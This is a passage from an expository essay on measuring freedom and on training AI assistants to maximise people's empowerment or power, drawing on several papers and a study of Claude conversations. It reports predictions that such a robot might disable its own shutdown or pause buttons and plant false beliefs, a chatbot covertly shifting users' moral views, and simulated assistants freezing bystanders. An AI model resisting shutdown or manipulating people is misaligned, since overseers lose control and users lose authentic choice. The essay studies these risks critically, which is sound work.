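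This is a good answer to the claim that we cannot measure freedom, but we still need value judgments to choose a measure. Carter accepts this and claims only that his measure is neutral between ethical views about how to live. Counting options is not enough to achieve even this more modest neutrality. In one of Garnett's examples, a state permits only heterosexual marriage but offers a wide choice of fonts for the licence. If every font counted as a separate option, that state, with forty fonts, would seem to offer more freedom to marry than a state with one font that also allowed same-sex marriage. To avoid this result, we must decide that fonts matter very little.

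*Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation* (Shnayderman 2019) defends measures that go further, making the amount of freedom itself depend on both the value and the physical extent of a person's options. Carter objects to these measures, as he does to Kramer's weights, because they bring back the value of particular freedoms. Shnayderman responds that measures of more ordinary things sometimes involve values too. For example, we usually measure food by its calories rather than by how filling it is, probably because we care about energy and obesity.

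The example of food shows that our values can determine what we measure. But once we decide to measure calories, the number of calories in an apple doesn't depend on how much anyone values apples. Garnett makes a similar point, that having better apples doesn't mean having more of them. Shnayderman's argument is more convincing when we have to add up very different things. The freedom to worship and the freedom to drive have no obvious common unit, and a physical measure provides one only by ignoring most of what people care about in both.

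A diner choosing a restaurant for herself has no reason to be neutral about her own tastes, so a measure like Arrow's should suit her. An official comparing the freedom of thousands of strangers has more reason to count options she does not value, since some of them may matter greatly to other people. But she must first decide when two options are different enough to count separately, such as whether a marriage licence available in two fonts counts as two options.

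## How AI assistants are trained to widen what a person can reach

Designers of AI assistants often don't know what a user wants. One approach is for the assistant to infer her goal from her behaviour and then help her reach it. But people make mistakes, don't always know what they want, and change their minds, so the assistant can infer the wrong goal and act on it. Some designers instead build assistants that widen a person's *reachable outcomes*, the future states she can bring about. For example, a robot that clears a blocked corridor helps her whichever room she is heading for.

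To train an assistant this way, designers need a number for it to increase. The best-known candidate is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions influence what happens later, rather than how many options they have.

### Influence measured in bits

Empowerment is the maximum *mutual information* between a person's actions and later states. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, on average. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If A stands for the actions and S for the later state, then

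I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is our uncertainty about the state before we know what she did, and H(S | A) is what remains once we know. To find her empowerment, we look for the pattern of behaviour that makes I(A; S) as large as possible.

Suppose the diner always gets the dish she orders. Once we know her order, we know which dish she will get, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest, at log₂ 3, when she is equally likely to order fish, stew or curry. Her empowerment is therefore about 1.58 bits. As *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains, when each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the actions can lead to.

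Now suppose the waiter brings the dish she ordered 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Her order then leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about which dish will arrive, so her empowerment falls to 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66 bits. She can still order any of the three dishes, but she has less influence over what she gets than someone choosing reliably between two, whose empowerment is one bit. If the waiter brought a random dish whatever she said, her empowerment would be zero. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) likewise notes that an agent has zero empowerment if all its actions lead to the same next state.

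In this example, ordering each dish equally often gives the maximum because the waiter is equally careless about all three. If he made mistakes only with some dishes, a computer would usually have to search for the best pattern of orders. This search is slow even for a simple robot, and much slower when each action has effects over many steps.

### From a robot's own control to a person's

Researchers first used empowerment to get a single artificial agent to explore when it had no task. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani discussed robots that would protect and increase a human's empowerment. *AvE* (2020), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, turned this idea into a method for training assistants. As a stand-in for empowerment, it measured how widely a person's final positions would vary if she moved at random. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues,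 introduced a method that could handle more complicated settings, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

Myers and colleagues changed the assistant's objective to *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the person's actions and later states given how she and the assistant actually behave. Klyubin's definition instead measures how much influence she would have if she behaved in whatever way gave her the most. The assistant maximises effective empowerment summed over time, so it has a reason to help her reach situations in which her actions will matter.

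The two measures can differ a lot. If the diner's moods lead her to order fish half the time, curry 30% of the time and stew 20% of the time, her effective empowerment is 1.49 bits, slightly below the maximum of 1.58. If she orders fish every night, her effective empowerment is zero because her order is completely predictable, but her original empowerment is still 1.58 bits because she could order something else.

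Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because researchers need only records of what people do. Myers and colleagues also proved that increasing it guarantees a person a minimum level of success, averaged over the goals she might have. The proof assumes, among other things, that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that she can eventually reach any state. Real people's goals are not spread evenly, so someone could gain a great deal of influence over things she will never care about.

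### Leaving the unpredictable decisions to the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block that starts well but then solves the wrong problem, and a programmer who accepts it has to find and fix the part that went wrong. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and then stop.

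Their method, called Empower, needs only a collection of finished programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point. The text before the cut is what the programmer has written so far.
2. Ask a language model how probable each continuation is, taking the text that actually followed one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Keep the longest continuation for which −log₂ p < η, where p is the probability of the whole continuation and η is a threshold the researchers choose.
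4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that much.

With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 2^−0.32, or about 0.8. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.6. The first three have a combined probability of 0.94, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.56. So the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

We learn little about where a program is going from a token we can predict, and the token's effective empowerment cannot exceed the uncertainty about which token the programmer will write next. By writing the predictable text, the assistant brings her sooner to a point where her next action makes a difference. But an unpredictable choice isn't always important. For example, the name she gives a variable may be hard to guess but doesn't change what the program does.

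Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with language models simulating the programmer. They trained assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions, including solutions that failed, and tested them on 554 contest problems. At each turn, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the final program passed every test. The best alternative is the highest scorer among untrained assistants and assistants trained to suggest a fixed or random amount of text.

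| Assistant | Simulated programmer | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in all six pairings, though its two-point lead in the fifth row could easily be chance. According to the paper's abstract, it improved on an assistant trained in the ordinary way by an average of 192%. In the detailed results, only the Llama assistant improved by about that much, and only over particular versions. It gained 191% over the version trained to suggest 20 tokens when paired with the Llama programmer, and 184% over the version trained to suggest ten when paired with the Gemma programmer.

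The researchers also ran a study in which 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was a Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable to Empower would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time. Eleven rated its suggestions more relevant, which could well be chance.

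People accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. After accepting a suggestion, they deleted an average of 9.6 characters of Empower's text and 12.9 of the other's. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. These results show which assistant people preferred and how much of its text they kept, not whether it helped them write better programs.

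The study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations, η = 4, which lets the assistant suggest text with a probability as low as 6%. Ellis and colleagues chose this value because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. People seem to have wanted an assistant that guessed more boldly than "write only the obvious" suggests, but less often than the untrained one.

### When helping one person costs another

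Programmers in this study worked alone, but in shared spaces, giving one person more influence may leave someone else with less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulated room, a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. An assistant can move boxes, and its training rewards it only for increasing the user's effective empowerment.

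To estimate a person's empowerment, the researchers simulate each first move she could make, followed by two steps in which everyone moves at random, and record where she ends up. If different first moves tend to take her to different squares, she has a lot of influence over where she ends up. The researchers add up these estimates over the episode, giving later ones slightly less weight. They count the bystander as disempowered if her total is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

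They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. For comparison, they trained assistants on the same layouts to help the user reach her particular goal. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
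| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could not pull boxes pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed her because that would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps repeatedly froze her when she tried to move near the user.

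Assistants trained to empower the user did less harm than goal-serving ones, but the difference was statistically significant only when the assistants could move any box. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving assistants froze the bystander because her movements interfered with the user's goal. An empowering assistant treats the bystander's movements as random, so it has less reason to stop her.

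These percentages do not measure how often assistants would harm bystanders in real life. The researchers generated layouts in which boxes hemmed in the user, so that she needed help. They also counted any drop below the result of a random assistant, which may sometimes help the bystander by accident because it also moves boxes.

In a further experiment, they trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user disempowered the bystander, the new assistant gave the bystander more influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer of her goals. A designer who wants to protect bystanders must decide how much the user should give up for them, and maximizing the sum of their empowerment is only one way to do so.

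### Counting the goals a person could attain

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2026) propose a measure that replaces influence with the ability to attain goals and includes rules for comparing people. They start from Sen's idea that what matters is what people are able to do and be. They treat a *goal* as a set of states of the world. For example, the goal of being home by dark is the set of states in which the person is at home and it is not yet dark. Their robot has a list of goals a person might have, but it never tries to find out which of them the person actually has.

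For each goal g, the robot estimates C(g), her capability to attain it. C(g) is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, reduced by a factor γ for each step it takes. If γ is 0.9 and she has an 80% chance of getting home in exactly two steps, and no chance later, then C(g) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. The robot predicts how she would really behave, including the mistakes she would make. Her individual power is

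I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers every goal on the list and ζ is a number greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If she can choose which of k goals to attain, with certainty and without delay, her power is log₂ k, the same as her empowerment.

They derive this formula from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived counting. Two of the axioms determine what information the robot may use:

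- *Consequentialism* (C1): her capability to attain a goal depends only on how probable each course of events is, given how she, the robot and everyone else would act. Two robots that make the same events equally likely give her the same capability, whatever reasons lie behind their behaviour.
- *Neutrality* (I1): her power depends only on how many goals she can attain with each probability, not on which goals they are. Someone with a 90% chance of becoming a surgeon and a 20% chance of owning a yacht has as much power as she would with the two chances swapped.

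Neutrality and three other axioms imply that the measure must add up a score for each goal. Another axiom says that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, which is why ζ must be above 1. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) illustrates this by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Each toss gives a 50% chance of either of two outcomes, and all four outcomes are different. With ζ = 2, the choice between certain outcomes gives log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, and the choice between tosses gives log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the person controls which coin is tossed as fully as which certain outcome happens.

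The logarithm comes from an axiom that a person's power over unrelated decisions is the sum of her power over each one. If the diner can choose any of three dishes and then any of two films, she can reach six combinations, and her power over the whole evening is log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 2.

Neutrality makes the list of goals very important. If the list has separate entries for owning a red car and owning a blue car but only one for having a family, cars will count for more. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list can be distorted this way, or manipulated, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal so that nobody has to write a list. But somebody must still decide how finely to divide the world into states, so the problem of near-duplicate options remains.

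### How attaining goals differs from having influence

Heitzig and Potham proved that individual power with ζ = 1 is never lower than empowerment when someone who makes no mistakes faces a single decision and each final outcome counts as one goal. With the careless waiter, for example, the diner's power is log₂ (3 × 0.8) = 1.26 bits and her empowerment is 0.66 bits. With ζ = 2, her power falls to 0.94 bits. If she often misread the menu, her power would fall further but her empowerment would stay the same, because empowerment depends on what she could do at her best.

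The later paper *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far apart empowerment and power can be. It adds a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. High power guarantees some goal revelation, and empowerment is always at least as high as goal revelation, but neither relationship holds in reverse.

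Suppose the diner orders by pressing one of three buttons, but they are miswired, so the fish button brings stew, the stew button brings curry and the curry button brings fish. If she trusts the labels, her empowerment is still 1.58 bits, because each button reliably brings a different dish. Anyone who knew about the wiring could tell what she wanted from what she got. But her capability to attain each of these goals is zero, because she never gets the dish she wants. An assistant that maximised only empowerment would have no reason to repair the buttons. It might even give her control of a thousand lights she has no interest in instead. In simulations with random environments, the three quantities usually rose and fell together, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of them is a safe objective by itself.

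### What a power-maximising robot would do

Heitzig and Potham predict how a robot would behave if it tried to increase human power over the long term. They prove some predictions for very simple situations and offer others as hypotheses, but report no experiments.

One prediction is that the robot would limit how many options it offers, whereas an empowerment-maximising robot would keep adding them. Suppose a person is e^β times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option, where β measures how careful she is. The best number of options is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. She would pick correctly only about 53% of the time from 19 options, compared with 83% from five, but her power would be 2.4 bits instead of 1.8. So the robot might still offer many more options than a cautious friend would.

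The robot would also check some orders before carrying them out. In one example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, and starts again when her answers differ, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking twice would lower it slightly because of the extra delay. The robot would also commit in advance to responding to commands in particular ways, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

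Heitzig and Potham compare people's power using the formula P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), which adds up a term for each person and gives most weight to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, if two people each have one bit of power, no gain to one can justify taking away the other's bit. Yang and colleagues' experiment uses a simple sum instead, so a user's gain of three bits would outweigh a bystander's loss of one.

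Some predictions are less reassuring. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. It might also resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham imagine a person with one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, where the robot can disable either button. Since people have less power without its help, the robot would usually disable the destroy button, unless it thought they were very unlikely to press it. It would leave the pause button working only if a pause was unlikely enough or would reduce people's power by a small enough amount. In one numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and it leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven.

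The more people depend on the robot, the more power they lose when it stops, and the more reason it has to keep running. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down or turn against people, so that it avoids making them dependent on it. If this worked, the robot should also be more willing to let people pause it, because they would lose less power while it was off.

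## Which values of choice an assistant that maximises reachable outcomes captures

An assistant that maximises reachable outcomes will often offer people choices, because a person with more choices can usually reach more outcomes. But people also want choices for other reasons, which the assistant's objective leaves out. We can see where that objective differs from people's reasons by giving the diner such an assistant and counting the outcomes she can reach.

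### Whether the assistant orders dinner

The restaurant serves fish, stew and curry. If the diner reads the menu and orders for herself, dinner will end too late for her to go out afterwards. She will spend the evening at home, so she can reach three outcomes, one for each dish. If the assistant orders the stew in advance without asking her, she can reach five outcomes, because she will have time for one of five activities: a film, a concert, a swim, a walk by the river or a visit to her sister.

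Both empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure of power assign log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to three certain outcomes and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits to five. If these were the only two possibilities, the assistant would order for her.

But the assistant could also ask whether she would like to order for herself. If asking takes no time, she can still have any of the three slow dinners or any of the five activities. That makes eight outcomes, or 3 bits, so the assistant asks. If asking takes enough time to rule out two activities, six outcomes remain, which is still better than five. If it rules out three, asking and ordering are equally good. If it rules out four, four outcomes remain, and the assistant orders the stew without asking.

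An assistant that maximises reachable outcomes does not take over whenever this would save time. It may ask a diner to choose among three dishes, but only because the dishes add to the number of reachable outcomes. Suppose that ordering in advance would leave time for 20 activities, and that asking would rule out four of them. Asking would then leave 19 outcomes (16 activities and three dishes) instead of 20, so the assistant would order without asking, although the diner would hardly miss the four activities.

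### Getting a result that suits her

Counting reachable outcomes captures the instrumental value of choice well when nobody knows what the diner wants. If every ranking of the eight evenings is equally likely, Arrow's measure of freedom rises with the number she can choose from. If the evenings score from 8 points for her favourite down to 1, she can expect 6.75 points when choosing from three evenings, 7.5 from five and 8 from all eight. The assistant's three courses of action therefore rank in the same order on Arrow's measure as on the count.

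Now suppose she has looked forward to a slow dinner all month. Each of the three evenings that include one is worth 20 points to her, and each of the five that begin with a hurried stew is worth 5. The count hasn't changed. If asking is quick, the assistant asks and she chooses the slow dinner. If asking would rule out four activities, the assistant orders the stew and she loses 15 points. Asking makes up for the assistant's ignorance of her tastes, but the assistant asks only when that keeps more outcomes reachable than ordering for her would.

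Outcomes also differ in how bad they are. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to weigh the power a person gains from something dangerous against the power she would lose by hurting herself with it, so it would hand the thing over only if it expected that she would most probably not hurt herself. This accounts for injuries that prevent people from doing things. But harms that are very unpleasant without closing many options, such as a few days of bad toothache, would hardly affect the count.

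### Freedom whatever it consists of

An assistant that maximises reachable outcomes comes closest to capturing the non-specific value that Carter finds in freedom. The neutrality axiom that Heitzig and Potham adopt ignores what the options are worth, as does Carter's way of measuring freedom. If we don't know which of the five activities will turn out to matter to the diner, both we and the assistant have a reason to keep all of them open.

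But the count depends on how we distinguish outcomes. Suppose the kitchen can make each dish mild or hot. If we count these as different outcomes, the diner can reach six evenings, or 2.58 bits, by ordering for herself, so the assistant would let her order instead of ordering for her. The result changes only because we have described the food in more detail. We could reverse it again by distinguishing the films she could see.

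Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this risk. They say that convenient but inaccurate assumptions could enter through the choice of possible goals and the level of detail in the robot's model of the world, among other places, and they call for independent researchers to try to make the approach fail. Carter's physical measure would settle the question about the spices, because a mild curry and a hot one make almost the same difference to the world. But a designer who adopted it would face Garnett's objection about the fifty wines instead.

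Carter could also object to the word "maximises". He thinks freedom has specific value as well, and that people can sometimes be better off with less freedom overall. His view therefore gives a reason for including the number of reachable outcomes in an assistant's objective, but not for making it the only goal.

### Words to a spouse

The objective does worst with demonstrative value. Suppose a man is typing an anniversary message to his wife, using an assistant trained by the method of Ellis and colleagues, which writes the text it can predict and leaves the rest to the person. If the words "I love you" have a probability of 0.9 after "Happy anniversary", the assistant suggests them, because −log₂ 0.9 is about 0.15, which is below the threshold of 0.32 in their simulations. It stops at the name of the restaurant, which it can't predict.

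The man may care much more about writing "I love you" himself than about typing the restaurant's name. The words are predictable because so many husbands write them, but they matter to his wife because he is the one telling her. An assistant that maximises reachable outcomes would still write them for him. By its count he loses no outcome, since his wife receives the same message whoever composes it, and he gains a little time for something else.

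Defenders of the method can reply that he is free to reject the suggestion, and that filling in the standard words lets him concentrate on what only he could add, such as a memory from the past year. For many messages that seems worthwhile. Ellis and colleagues also tested their method on computer programs, where the predictable parts usually express very little about anyone. They had the assistant guess instead of asking because questions can interrupt and burden people, which makes sense when the missing text is something like a closing bracket.

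People also use assistants for more personal writing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during a week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since they could seldom observe people's real values, they mainly had language models rate each conversation's potential to cause one of these problems.

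For each of the three problems, fewer than one conversation in a thousand was rated severe. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received a moderate or severe rating, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Software development is also where researchers have tested an empowering language model, so they have tested it in an area where people seem to lose little by letting an assistant write for them.

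In one pattern, people had Claude write romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It supplied the exact wording and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. They sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. In a group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many immediately regretted it. The researchers' summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me", which is illustrative and not an exact quotation.

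These people could have written their own messages, so they had no fewer options. They may even have been able to reach more outcomes, since they could now send messages they couldn't have composed. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about someone who is too busy to comment on a plan to clear a forest and has an AI system draft the comment. If the draft misrepresents her view, they count her as disempowered, although she can still submit a comment of her own.

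We can't tell from the study how often this happens. About 0.018% of conversations contained signs that people had acted against their own values, but the researchers could detect this only if the person mentioned it in the same conversation, and they studied only one company's assistant. They also don't assume that deferring to an assistant is bad for people, since someone may gladly leave a decision to another person and be content with the result. Scanlon would agree, because on his view a person who doesn't care whether a message reflects her loses no demonstrative value by delegating it.

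People would also rather not have some choices because of what making them would express. Scanlon might prefer to have no say in whether his friend or a stranger gets a job. An assistant that maximised his reachable outcomes would try to give him the decision, because he could then bring about either appointment.

### Who gets asked to confirm

The symbolic value of choice depends on comparisons between people, which a count of one person's outcomes leaves out. Suppose a family orders dinner through a robot built on the measure that Heitzig and Potham proposed, and each person chooses between two dishes. The granddaughter gives the wrong order one time in a hundred, and her grandmother one time in ten. If each extra step reduces the value of success by 1%, asking the grandmother to confirm raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking the granddaughter would lower hers from 0.9801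 to 0.9796. So the robot asks only the grandmother whether she is sure.

The grandmother can have either dish and is more likely to get the one she wants, so her measured power has gone up. But the robot has shown everyone at the table that it trusts her less than the others. It could avoid this by asking everyone to confirm. That would be only slightly worse for the rest of the family, but any loss to them gives the robot a reason not to do it.

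The number of outcomes a person can reach can also be the same in two situations when only one of them is insulting. If a doctor chooses between two similar antibiotics for an elderly patient, she has one option whether he chooses for everyone on the ward or only for her, but he slights her only in the second case. An assistant maximising her reachable outcomes would advise the doctor to consult her in both cases. This is the right advice in the second case, but the assistant's reason, that she could reach more outcomes, applies equally to the first. If its designers treated the two drugs as one outcome, the assistant would have no reason to recommend consulting her in either case.

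One reply is that the robot would learn to be polite. Heitzig and Potham expect it to follow social norms that generally help people attain their goals, and a norm of consulting every adult probably does. But some polite customs make people slightly less efficient, so the robot might not follow them. For example, it may be kinder not to question an old woman's order in front of her family, even if she sometimes gets the wrong dish.

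Another reply is that insults have consequences. If the grandmother loses confidence and stops speaking up, she will be able to reach fewer outcomes later, and a robot that plans far ahead would take this into account. This reply covers some of the worst cases, but it makes the wrong depend on how she reacts. If she is too self-assured to be discouraged, the robot has no reason to avoid insulting her, even though she could still reasonably object.

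### Bans and snowstorms

Sen's Natasha wants to go out for the evening. If the guardians of society forbid it or a snowstorm blocks the roads, she can only stay at home, and her power falls from 1 bit to 0 in both cases. This follows from Heitzig and Potham's first axiom, which makes a person's capability depend only on how probable each course of events is.

The count of reachable outcomes falls when the guardians order her to go out, even though she was going anyway, because she can no longer stay in. But a gas leak that forced her out of the house would reduce the count just as much. Sen objects that somebody forced her, and we can't tell from the number of outcomes whether anybody did.

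An assistant that cares about Natasha's long-term options has reason to resist her guardians' ban more strongly than a snowstorm only if it expects the ban to restrict her future evenings more. This is often the case, because snow melts, while guardians who have forbidden one outing may well forbid the next. If snow blocked the roads as often as the guardians intervened, the assistant would have no reason to mind one more than the other.

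Like the official who might order Natasha out to protect other women, the assistant might force her out itself. Suppose that this would protect two women, and that a woman has 1 bit of power if she can decide for herself and 0 if she can't. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power ranks two women with 1 bit each above one woman with 1 bit, however much extra weight we give to the least powerful. So the formula doesn't protect Natasha's choice here, although it does protect a person's last bit of power from being traded for gains to someone equally powerful.

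### Acting for one's own reasons

In Frankfurt's example, Jones votes Republican for his own reasons, so a device in his brain that would have forced him to vote that way stays idle. Because the device leaves him only one vote he can bring about, an assistant that maximised his reachable outcomes would remove it, even though it has never intervened. The objective therefore protects leeway, the ability to do otherwise. Sourcehood theorists could also support removing the device, because Jones might one day change his mind, while still holding that it made him no less responsible for his vote.

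Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. They say the agent with the key has more influence, even if it chooses not to leave. This is right if influence depends on what each agent could do, which Yang and colleagues come close to measuring in their estimates by trying out different first moves. But if we measured influence by how each agent normally behaves, one that never used its key would score no higher than one without a key.

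An assistant could also leave both votes open and persuade Jones to want to vote Republican, and he could still reach two outcomes. Under the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose, the assistant calculates how well Jones could pursue each possible goal, whatever his actual goal is. Changing what he wants therefore doesn't change his power, unless it also makes him worse at pursuing something else.

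Effective empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave, would discourage some kinds of manipulation and reward others. The diner's usual pattern of orders gives her a score of 1.49 bits. An assistant that persuaded her to order stew every night would reduce this to zero. But persuading her to like all three dishes equally, so that she ordered each a third of the time, would raise it to 1.58 bits by changing only her tastes.

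Scanlon lists ordinary ways governments manipulate opinion: controlling where people get their information, bombarding them with one side of a question, and using fear or other stimuli to distract them from it. Conversations with a chatbot may be able to do something similar on a small scale. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to shift the participant's judgment in four of the discussions but not in another four.

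The persuasive conversations made people stricter or more lenient, as the researchers intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The ordinary conversations had no effect. Participants didn't realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated the two versions as equally likeable and convincing. Their views about punishment did not shift. The experiment was small and used a chatbot instructed to persuade, so it doesn't show that assistants normally have this effect. But it shows that people's judgments can change without their noticing, while they keep every option they had before.

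Defenders can say that much manipulation works by giving people false beliefs, which lead to mistakes and so reduce the power that Heitzig and Potham measure. Heitzig and Potham also suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about one another's behaviour differ from its own model, so that it has less reason to lie about what others are likely to do. These are good replies about deception, but a person can also come to value different things without believing anything false.

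### Options the assistant could take back

The diner's eight outcomes depend on the assistant. It could ignore her answer and order the stew anyway, but it won't, so the count includes all eight. Yang and colleagues distinguish outcomes a person can reach through her own actions from those that are possible only because other people bring them about. Their measure excludes the second kind, which is an advantage over checking what could still happen. But the measure doesn't help here, because an assistant that always does what the diner says gives her actions great influence. Pettit would say she is in the same position as Nora, who can do nearly anything as long as her husband allows it.

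We could try giving less weight to options held at the assistant's discretion. Suppose the diner can always order for herself, but needs the assistant's help to free time for the five activities. If each activity counts half as much as a dish, the five are worth 2.5, less than the three dishes, and the assistant should let her order. If each counts for more than 0.6, the assistant should order for her. But if the assistant could override any of her choices, all eight options would have the same reduced weight, so the discount wouldn't change its preferences for that evening, though it would still affect whether she should rely on such an assistant.

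If the robot assumed that it might fail, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, it would itself discount the options it controls. But the discount would depend on how likely the robot is to fail, so an extremely reliable robot would count those options almost in full, which Sen would probably accept. Pettit's objection is about the diner's standing, and it applies even to a perfectly reliable master. To answer him, the diner would need to be able to dismiss the robot whenever she likes, but the robot would have a reason to take that power away if it thought its help was valuable enough.

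### Whether the objective can be repaired

Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some subtle but potentially important aspects of power, so they recommend that the robot tend towards actions with higher scores rather than always take the highest-scoring one. If we set the other parameters of their rule to 1, the probability of each action in the dinner case is proportional to the number of outcomes it leaves open. The robot would ask half the time, order without asking 31% of the time, and leave the diner to order 19% of the time. Choosing this way makes extreme behaviour less likely, but it doesn't make the robot more careful about the choices the diner wants to make herself.

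One possible repair is to record who made each choice. We would then be counting what Sen calls comprehensive outcomes instead of culmination outcomes, so "stew that she ordered" and "stew that the assistant ordered" would count as different outcomes. This does not change the count in the dinner case, because each of the eight evenings can come about in only one way.

Suppose, however, that she can also go straight home after eating the stew the assistant orders. This is the same evening as one she could have had by ordering the stew herself, unless we record who ordered, in which case they are two different evenings. The table compares the counts. Its last column returns to the original case but counts each dish she orders herself as two outcomes.

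| What the assistant does | Original count | Can go home early, who ordered ignored | Can go home early, who ordered recorded | Her own orders count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her to order | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Orders for her | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Asks her first | 8 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

Recording who ordered the meal adds an outcome in one place but leaves the ranking unchanged. The assistant still prefers to order for her rather than let her order, because "curry that she ordered" counts for no more than "a swim after stew that the assistant ordered". Adding detail about the cause doesn't help Natasha either. If we record why she is at home, "kept in by guardians" and "kept in by snow" are different outcomes, but each is still the only one she can reach.

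Weights change the ranking. If each dish she orders herself has a weight above 5/3, the assistant will let her order if the only alternative is to order for her. It will also ask her first, even if asking uses up all the time for other activities. But the neutrality axiom doesn't allow such weights, and somebody has to set them. Scanlon's normalized values could provide a starting point, with a high weight for words to a spouse and a low one for closing brackets. Designers who used them would be deciding which choices matter to people, which counting outcomes was supposed to avoid.

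Heitzig and Potham suggest a different kind of weight, based on how likely a person is to have each goal, which the robot would update as it learned about her. They see this as a middle way between their robot and one that infers what people want. It would help the diner who had looked forward to a slow dinner, but it would do little for the husband, because he almost certainly has the goal of sending his wife a loving message and the assistant can achieve that for him in a second. To help him, the measure would also need to include how much he wants to write the message himself.

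The assistant could find this out by asking, even when counting reachable outcomes favours not asking. But what people say at the time may not reflect what they would want later. Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of positive ratings than average, but those in which people showed signs of having acted against their own values had a much lower share. Many people seem to like letting the assistant write a message for them and regret it only after sending it, although Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer.

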